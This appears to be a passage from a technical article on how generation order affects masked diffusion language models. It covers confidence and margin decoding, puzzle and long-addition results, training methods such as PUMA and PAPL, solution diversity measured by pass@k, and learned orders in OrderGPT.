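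Real models don't predict tokens equally well in every order. Kim and colleagues found that one masked diffusion model had a loss of 3.171 on ordinary text when it predicted the tokens from left to right and 3.245 when it predicted them in random orders. They also prove, assuming a conjecture from statistical physics, that some of the prediction problems in training are intractable even for simple kinds of text. In these texts, some tokens are random and the rest are computed from them, as a product is computed from its factors. Predicting the computed tokens from the random ones is easy, but the model is also trained to predict the random tokens from the computed ones.

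### Choosing the next blank

The original way to generate text with such a model was to fill the blanks in random order. Confidence decoding instead gives each blank the score

c_i = max p(v | visible tokens), with v running over the vocabulary,

and fills the blank with the highest score, using its most probable token. The model then recomputes all its predictions, because the new token may make other blanks easier. The idea is to do the easy parts first and use them to work out the hard ones.

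The score can be misleading when two tokens are almost equally likely. Kim and colleagues therefore use the margin, which is the difference between the two highest probabilities. Suppose a model has to choose between these two blanks in a Sudoku:

| Blank | Most likely digits | Confidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 (48%), 7 (47%) | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| B | 5 (45%), 1 (10%) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Confidence decoding fills blank A, where the model gives 3 and 7 similar probabilities, while the margin rule fills blank B. Other systems use entropy, which depends on the whole probability distribution.

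All these rules pick the blank that looks best at the moment, without considering the order as a whole. In *Attention-Based Sampler for Diffusion Language Models*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) looked for the order that gives a text the highest probability. In their simplified model of a transformer, even minimizing an estimate of the loss from a bad order is NP-hard. Their practical rule is to first fill the blanks that the other positions attend to most.

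### Puzzles with a different order each time

Kim and colleagues tested masked diffusion models on Sudoku and on Zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to work out, for example, who owns which pet. The best solving order differs from puzzle to puzzle. They compared these models with two kinds of autoregressive model, one trained without information about the order and one trained on each puzzle's solving order. The table gives the share of puzzles each model solved completely.

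| Model | Sudoku | Harder Sudoku | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, no order given | 9.7% | not reported | 80.3% |
| Autoregressive, taught the order | 87.2% | 32.6% | 91.2% |
| Masked diffusion, random order | 6.9% | 3.6% | 76.9% |
| Masked diffusion, confidence | 18.5% | 9.4% | 98.5% |
| Masked diffusion, margin | 89.5% | 49.9% | 98.3% |

The three masked diffusion rows for each puzzle come from the same trained model, so changing the generation order alone raised its Sudoku score from 6.9% to 89.5%. With the margin rule, it also did better than the autoregressive model trained on correct orders, which was seven times as large. Kim and colleagues attribute the margin rule's advantage over the confidence rule to the many Sudoku cells in which two digits look about equally likely. The two rules did equally well on Zebra puzzles.

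The harder Sudokus require either strategies absent from the training puzzles or trying a digit and taking it back if it fails. The margin rule still solved half of them.

A simpler test by Kim and colleagues shows why order matters so much. They generated sequences in which 25 tokens are random and each of the other 275 records whether three of the random ones are all equal. Always giving the more common answer would be right 75% of the time. The model got 78.1% of these 275 tokens right when it generated the sequence in random order, and 93.8% when it chose the order based on its own certainty. Once the random tokens have been generated, each of the others depends on only three of them.

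*Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* (2026) replaces the fixed rules with a small network that learns which blank the model is most likely to fill correctly. The network did better than the common rules on Sudoku and on the kind of logical formulas that Lin and colleagues used in their proof.

### A confident answer without the carry

A model can be confident in a token because it has worked it out, or because the token fits a pattern that is usually right. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) uses long addition to tell these cases apart, because we know exactly which digits each digit of the sum depends on.

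As in 147 + 255, a column whose two digits sum to 9 passes on whatever carry it receives. Kim and No call a run of such columns a carry chain, and the column to the left of the run its head. Here is a short example:

```
  5 4 7 3 8
+ 1 5 2 6 6
-----------
  7 0 0 0 4
```

The ones digits sum to 14, so a 1 carries to the left. The next three columns each sum to 9, so the 1 carries through them to the leading digit, which becomes 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.

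In one error that Kim and No show, a carry arrived through a chain at a column with the digits 5 and 1, but the model wrote 6 instead of 7. The sum 5 + 1 is too small to send on a carry, even if one arrives, and the model seems to have computed the digit as if no carry arrived either. It made the opposite mistake at a column with the digits 9 and 5, which always sends on a carry. The model added 1 although no carry had arrived, writing 5 instead of 4.

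This shortcut uses information from the wrong side of the column, but a model can get most sums right by using only a few columns, because long carry chains are rare. High confidence is therefore justified except on sums with a long chain.

Kim and No trained a two-layer model with 350,000 parameters on 20,000 random sums of 32-digit numbers. They had it fill in the answers either in order of confidence or from the rightmost digit to the leftmost. They ran the same comparison on LLaDA-8B, without further training but with four worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the share of completely correct answers. The chain lengths are minimums for the small model and exact for LLaDA.

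| Chain length | Small model, confidence | Small model, lowest digit first | LLaDA-8B, confidence | LLaDA-8B, lowest digit first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 100% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| 8 | not tested | not tested | 87.0% | 99.5% |
| 12 | 99.6% | 100% | not tested | not tested |
| 20 | 98.4% | 100% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 24 | 99.4% | 100% | 94.5% | 99.5% |
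| 28 | 99.2% | 100% | 91.5% | 100% |

The small model solved every tested sum when it filled in the lowest digit first, though it still had to predict every digit itself. Its errors under confidence decoding therefore came from the order it used. Starting with the lowest digit let the model compute each carry from nearby digits, as it did for the left-to-right models that wrote their answers in reverse.

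On sums with the longest carry chains, LLaDA got 17 of 200 wrong when it chose the order of the digits by confidence, and none when it wrote them in carry order. In 15 of the 17, it wrote a wrong digit at the head of the chain. It gave these digits an average probability of 0.96, although about half of the chain was still blank. The length of the chain can't be the only cause, since LLaDA made the most errors with chains of 8. Confidence order was far better than random order, which solved 48.5% of the sums with the longest chains.

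### Training that follows confidence

Random masking trains a model on many partly masked texts that confidence decoding seldom produces. Two recent training methods try to avoid this apparent waste. PUMA fills in correct tokens in the order of the model's confidence and trains on the resulting partly masked texts. PAPL keeps the random masks but gives more weight to hidden tokens that the model already predicts well.

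Both PUMA and PAPL made long carries harder. On carry chains of at least 28 columns, the small model's accuracy under confidence decoding fell from 99.2% with random masking to 90.8% with PUMA and 2.6% with PAPL. The PUMA model still got every sum right when it filled the lowest digit first, but the PAPL model reached only 3.0% in that order. PUMA had therefore reinforced a bad order without harming the model's ability to do these sums, which PAPL had damaged.

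In about a third of the cases that Kim and No examined, the PUMA model filled the head of the chain before any digit in the chain. It followed the shortcut in all 751 of these cases, getting 441 digits right and 310 wrong.

Letting the model revise its answer does not always repair such errors. Methods that turn doubtful digits back into blanks during generation raised PUMA's accuracy from 90.1% to at most 95.1%. Checking each digit of the finished answer against all the others raised it to 99.9%, but each round of checking takes 33 runs of the model.

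### Nested operations, mazes and Sudoku

If confidence decoding often ignored dependencies, filling an expression's values from the bottom up should help as well. Kim and No tested this on ListOps, a set of nested operations on digits. One of their examples is

SUMMOD(MAX(MIN(2, 5), 7), MIN(3, 8)),

where SUMMOD adds its arguments and keeps the last digit. The model has to write the value of every operation, in postfix order:

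| Place in the answer | Operation | Value | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIN(2, 5) | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | MAX(2, 7) | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | MIN(3, 8) | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | SUMMOD(7, 3) | 0 | 3 |

The answer is 2730. Under confidence decoding, the model may fill the four places in any order. In the bottom-up order, it has to finish each layer before starting the next, so it fills places 1 and 3, then 2, then 4.

With ordinary random masking, the order made no difference. The model had trained on expressions with up to five levels of nesting. At five levels, it got 99.6% of answers completely right in either order, which left almost nothing to improve. At six levels, it got 33.0% right in either order. If the values below each operation are correct, the bottom-up order leaves only one operation to do at a time, so order was probably not the main problem at this depth. The model may have had trouble following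 the structure of expressions deeper than any it had trained on.

The results for mazes depended on the length of the corridors. The model has to mark which cells lie on the only path from start to goal. A safe procedure is to rule out the dead ends, then any new dead ends that this creates, until only the path remains. In mazes with a corridor of at least 60 cells, the model solved 93.0% when it chose the order by confidence and 100% when it followed this procedure. When the minimum was 30 cells, choosing by confidence did better, with 98.8% against 95.0%, even though the procedure is safe.

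Kim and No also gave a model four numbers and a target, much like the problem of making 14 from 2, 3 and 4. For example, the numbers 86, 28, 13 and 31 can make 96:

```
86 + 28 = 114
31 − 13 = 18
114 − 18 = 96
```

The model found a valid solution to 53.0% of these puzzles when it chose its generation order by confidence, and 49.7% when it had to finish each equation before starting the next. The last equation contains the target, so, as with proofs, the order that suits checking a solution may not suit finding one.

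On Sudoku, the model filled 62.9% of the blank cells correctly when it ordered them by confidence, compared with 56.5% in random order. Two orders taken from a conventional solver gave 57.8% and 58.1%. When that solver gets stuck, it guesses a digit and goes back if the guess fails. If an order includes only the solver's successful guesses, the model can learn from it which cell to fill next, but not why the digit belongs there.

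PUMA helped here too, raising accuracy under confidence decoding to 75.3%. In a Sudoku, a cell often looks certain because its row, column and box rule out the other digits, so training the model on confident choices also trains it to make good ones. On the hardest 1% of puzzles, however, the model with ordinary training did no better when it filled in cells by confidence (35.7%) than in random order (37.0%).

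These scores count cells, while Kim and colleagues counted complete puzzles from another collection, so the two sets of Sudoku results are not directly comparable. Ordering by confidence beat random order overall in both. The margin rule made by far the largest difference in the earlier study, but Kim and No did not test it on Sudoku.

### One try and a thousand tries

Most puzzles have one correct answer, but a mathematical problem or a programming task usually has many correct solutions. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Flexibility Trap*, studied how the generation order affects the range of solutions a model can find. They used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the estimate is

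pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

One method can score higher than another with one try per problem but lower with many. Suppose method A always solves one of two problems and never solves the other, so it scores 50% however many tries it gets. If method B solves each problem 40% of the time, it scores 40% with one try but 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%, with ten.

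The table shows results for the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA-8B. "Flexible" means confidence decoding within blocks of 32 tokens, which is how developers commonly run such models. MBPP, like HumanEval, is a set of short programming tasks.

| Benchmark | One try, flexible | One try, left to right | 128 tries, flexible | 128 tries, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.6% | 78.0% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
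| MATH-500 | 30.4% | 27.9% | 71.4% | 75.6% |
| MBPP | 40.7% | 34.9% | 67.1% | 78.7% |
| HumanEval | 40.5% | 34.5% | 67.1% | 83.0% |

The flexible order did better in all four cases with one try per problem, but worse with 128. After 1,024 tries per problem on HumanEval, 21.3% of the problems had been solved only from left to right and 0.6% only in flexible order. HumanEval's original Python version has 164 problems, so this is 35 problems against one. Most of the problems solved in flexible order were also solved from left to right.

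Ni and colleagues also varied the size of the blocks. With blocks of one token, the model has to write from left to right, and larger blocks give it more choice of order. On HumanEval, the model solved fewer problems in 8, 32 or 128 tries as the blocks got larger.

### The skipped "therefore"

Their explanation is that words such as "therefore", "thus" and "since" often come at a point where the reasoning could go in several directions, which makes them hard to predict. A left-to-right model has to pick a word there before it can continue. Under confidence decoding, the model leaves the word blank and fills in later tokens that are easier to predict.

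For example, after a sentence about a discount, the next word might be "therefore", "however" or "suppose", and each would lead to a different continuation. If the model leaves that word blank and first writes that the total is 40 dollars, "therefore" may be the only word that still fits when it returns to the blank. In effect, the model has fixed a conclusion before deciding how to reason towards it.

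Ni and colleagues call this entropy degradation. Entropy, −Σ p · ln p over the possible tokens, is high when several tokens are about equally likely. On MATH-500, the average entropy of all tokens was similar in both orders, but the connectives' entropy when the model filled them in was much lower in flexible order.

This measurement is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers did not force the flexible model to fill in only the connectives early. They did test whether choosing tokens more randomly would restore the variety. Flexible order improved with more randomness, but its best result on HumanEval was still below the best left-to-right result.

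Generating tokens in random order did not restore the range of solutions either. The model solved 12.4% of HumanEval problems in one try and 64.9% within 128 tries. Random order doesn't favor easy tokens, but the model often has to write a token before there is any text near it, which can produce broken formulas with missing numbers. So removing the preference for easy tokens is not enough to get a wide range of solutions.

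The range of solutions matters for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each problem several times and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Ni and colleagues trained LLaDA this way while it wrote from left to right, and its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 78.6% to 89.1%. The same training with a fixed random order reached only 82.2%. After the left-to-right training, the model could still fill in several tokens at once, and the researchers tested it with confidence decoding. The best order for training therefore need not be the one developers use later.

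### Learning one order for a whole task

Confidence decoding chooses a new order for each text. In *OrderGPT*, Yang, Lyu and Hu (2026) instead have a model learn one order for a task and use it for every example. They first label the positions randomly, so that the labels do not reveal the text order, and train the model on random generation orders. During this training, they record A_ij, the model's average attention to position j when it predicts position i.

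Two positions are closely related if each pays attention to the other, which Yang and colleagues measure by W_ij = √(A_ij · A_ji). They then give each position i a coordinate z_i on a line and minimize

½ Σ W_ij (z_i − z_j)², with i and j running over all positions.

This puts closely related positions near each other. Keeping the average coordinate at 0 and the sum of the squares at 1 prevents all the positions from landing on the same point. Sorting the coordinates gives an order, and the software picks the direction in which later positions attend more to earlier ones. A small network learns to reproduce these orders during training, and the model gradually switches to the learned order.

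For English text, this order was almost exactly left to right. Its Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.997, so about 99.85% of pairs of positions were in left-to-right order. The next table gives perplexities on five collections of text. The any-order and random-order models had the same architecture and amount of training as OrderGPT.

| Test text | OrderGPT | Any order | One random order | GPT-2, as published |
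|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 51.0 | 69.3 | 67.7 | 45.0 |
| WikiText-2 | 45.1 | 57.6 | 53.6 | 42.4 |
| Penn Treebank | 132.8 | 161.2 | 149.5 | 138.4 |
| WikiText-103 | 39.2 | 55.6 | 51.8 | 41.6 |
| One Billion Word | 70.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 75.2 |

OrderGPT clearly did better than the models without a suitable order. The comparison with GPT-2 is less informative because GPT-2 was trained differently. In a smaller experiment on texts of 80 tokens, OrderGPT came close to the loss of an ordinary left-to-right model. RADD, an earlier masked diffusion model trained on all orders, has a published perplexity of 35.9 on WikiText-103, lower than OrderGPT's, so training on all orders doesn't necessarily make a model do badly.

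Other kinds of data led to other orders. When the model estimated the 3D positions of 133 points on a human body, it learned to place the face first, then the body and feet, then the hands, whereas the data set's own numbering starts with the body and feet. The learned order reduced the average error for the hands from 37.4 to 30.0 millimetres. The average error for the whole body fell only from 80.8 to 79.4 millimetres, which is within the variation between training runs. For a table of census data with 68 columns, the model learned to put related columns close together, which beat the original column order by a very small margin.

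Yang and colleagues also prove that order can matter even with unlimited training data. They consider a chain of variables in which each depends directly only on its neighbours. A model with a small output layer can predict the chain perfectly from either end. If it has to skip a variable, the correct prediction may be too complicated for that layer to represent, so no model of this kind can do as well in random orders.

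### Where the findings agree and conflict

Text order follows dependency order much more closely in programs than in Sudoku, which explains both the large gains on Sudoku and the losses in coverage on HumanEval. The cells of a Sudoku are written out row by row, whatever order a person would solve them in. People write prose and programs to be read from the beginning, so most of what a sentence or line of code depends on comes before it. OrderGPT's result supports this, because its training rewarded no particular direction and it still learned to generate text almost exactly left to right.

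But OrderGPT uses the same order for every text, so that order can only reflect what works on average. It could not generate the × before the bracket in (3 + 4) × 2 and then generate the next expression from left to right.

Kim and No, and Ni and colleagues, both found that confidence decoding puts off difficult decisions and makes later ones too early. They disagree about how this affects a single answer. Kim and No found that it caused mistakes in sums with long carries, while Ni and colleagues found that the flexible order was often more accurate in ordinary mathematics and programming. The choice of test problems explains much of this difference. Kim and No looked for rare cases in which a familiar pattern fails, such as a chain of 28 carries, which practically never occurs in random sums. On ordinary sums, LLaDA's confidence order was right 99.5% of the time.

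These researchers also draw different conclusions about training. Kim and No recommend random masking because it let the small model generate digits lowest first, an order nobody had taught it. Ni and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, got better results by training in a single order. Random masking keeps more orders available, but the model has to learn many predictions it may never need. The better choice depends on whether anyone knows a better order to use after training.

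People supplied that order in the sums and mazes, and the models did not reliably find it on their own. Similarly, the diffusion models asked for their answer first sometimes settled on one too soon, and those that told expression trees as stories gained no visible advantage from being free to choose their order. However, the models' internal states may contain some of the information needed to find a good order. Kim and No trained a linear probe to identify, from a model's internal state, the blanks whose carry can already be determined from the adjacent column. When they used the probe to choose LLaDA's next blank, the number of correct sums rose from 165 to 179 out of 180. For the small model with ordinary training, the same method lowered the number from 175 to 167.
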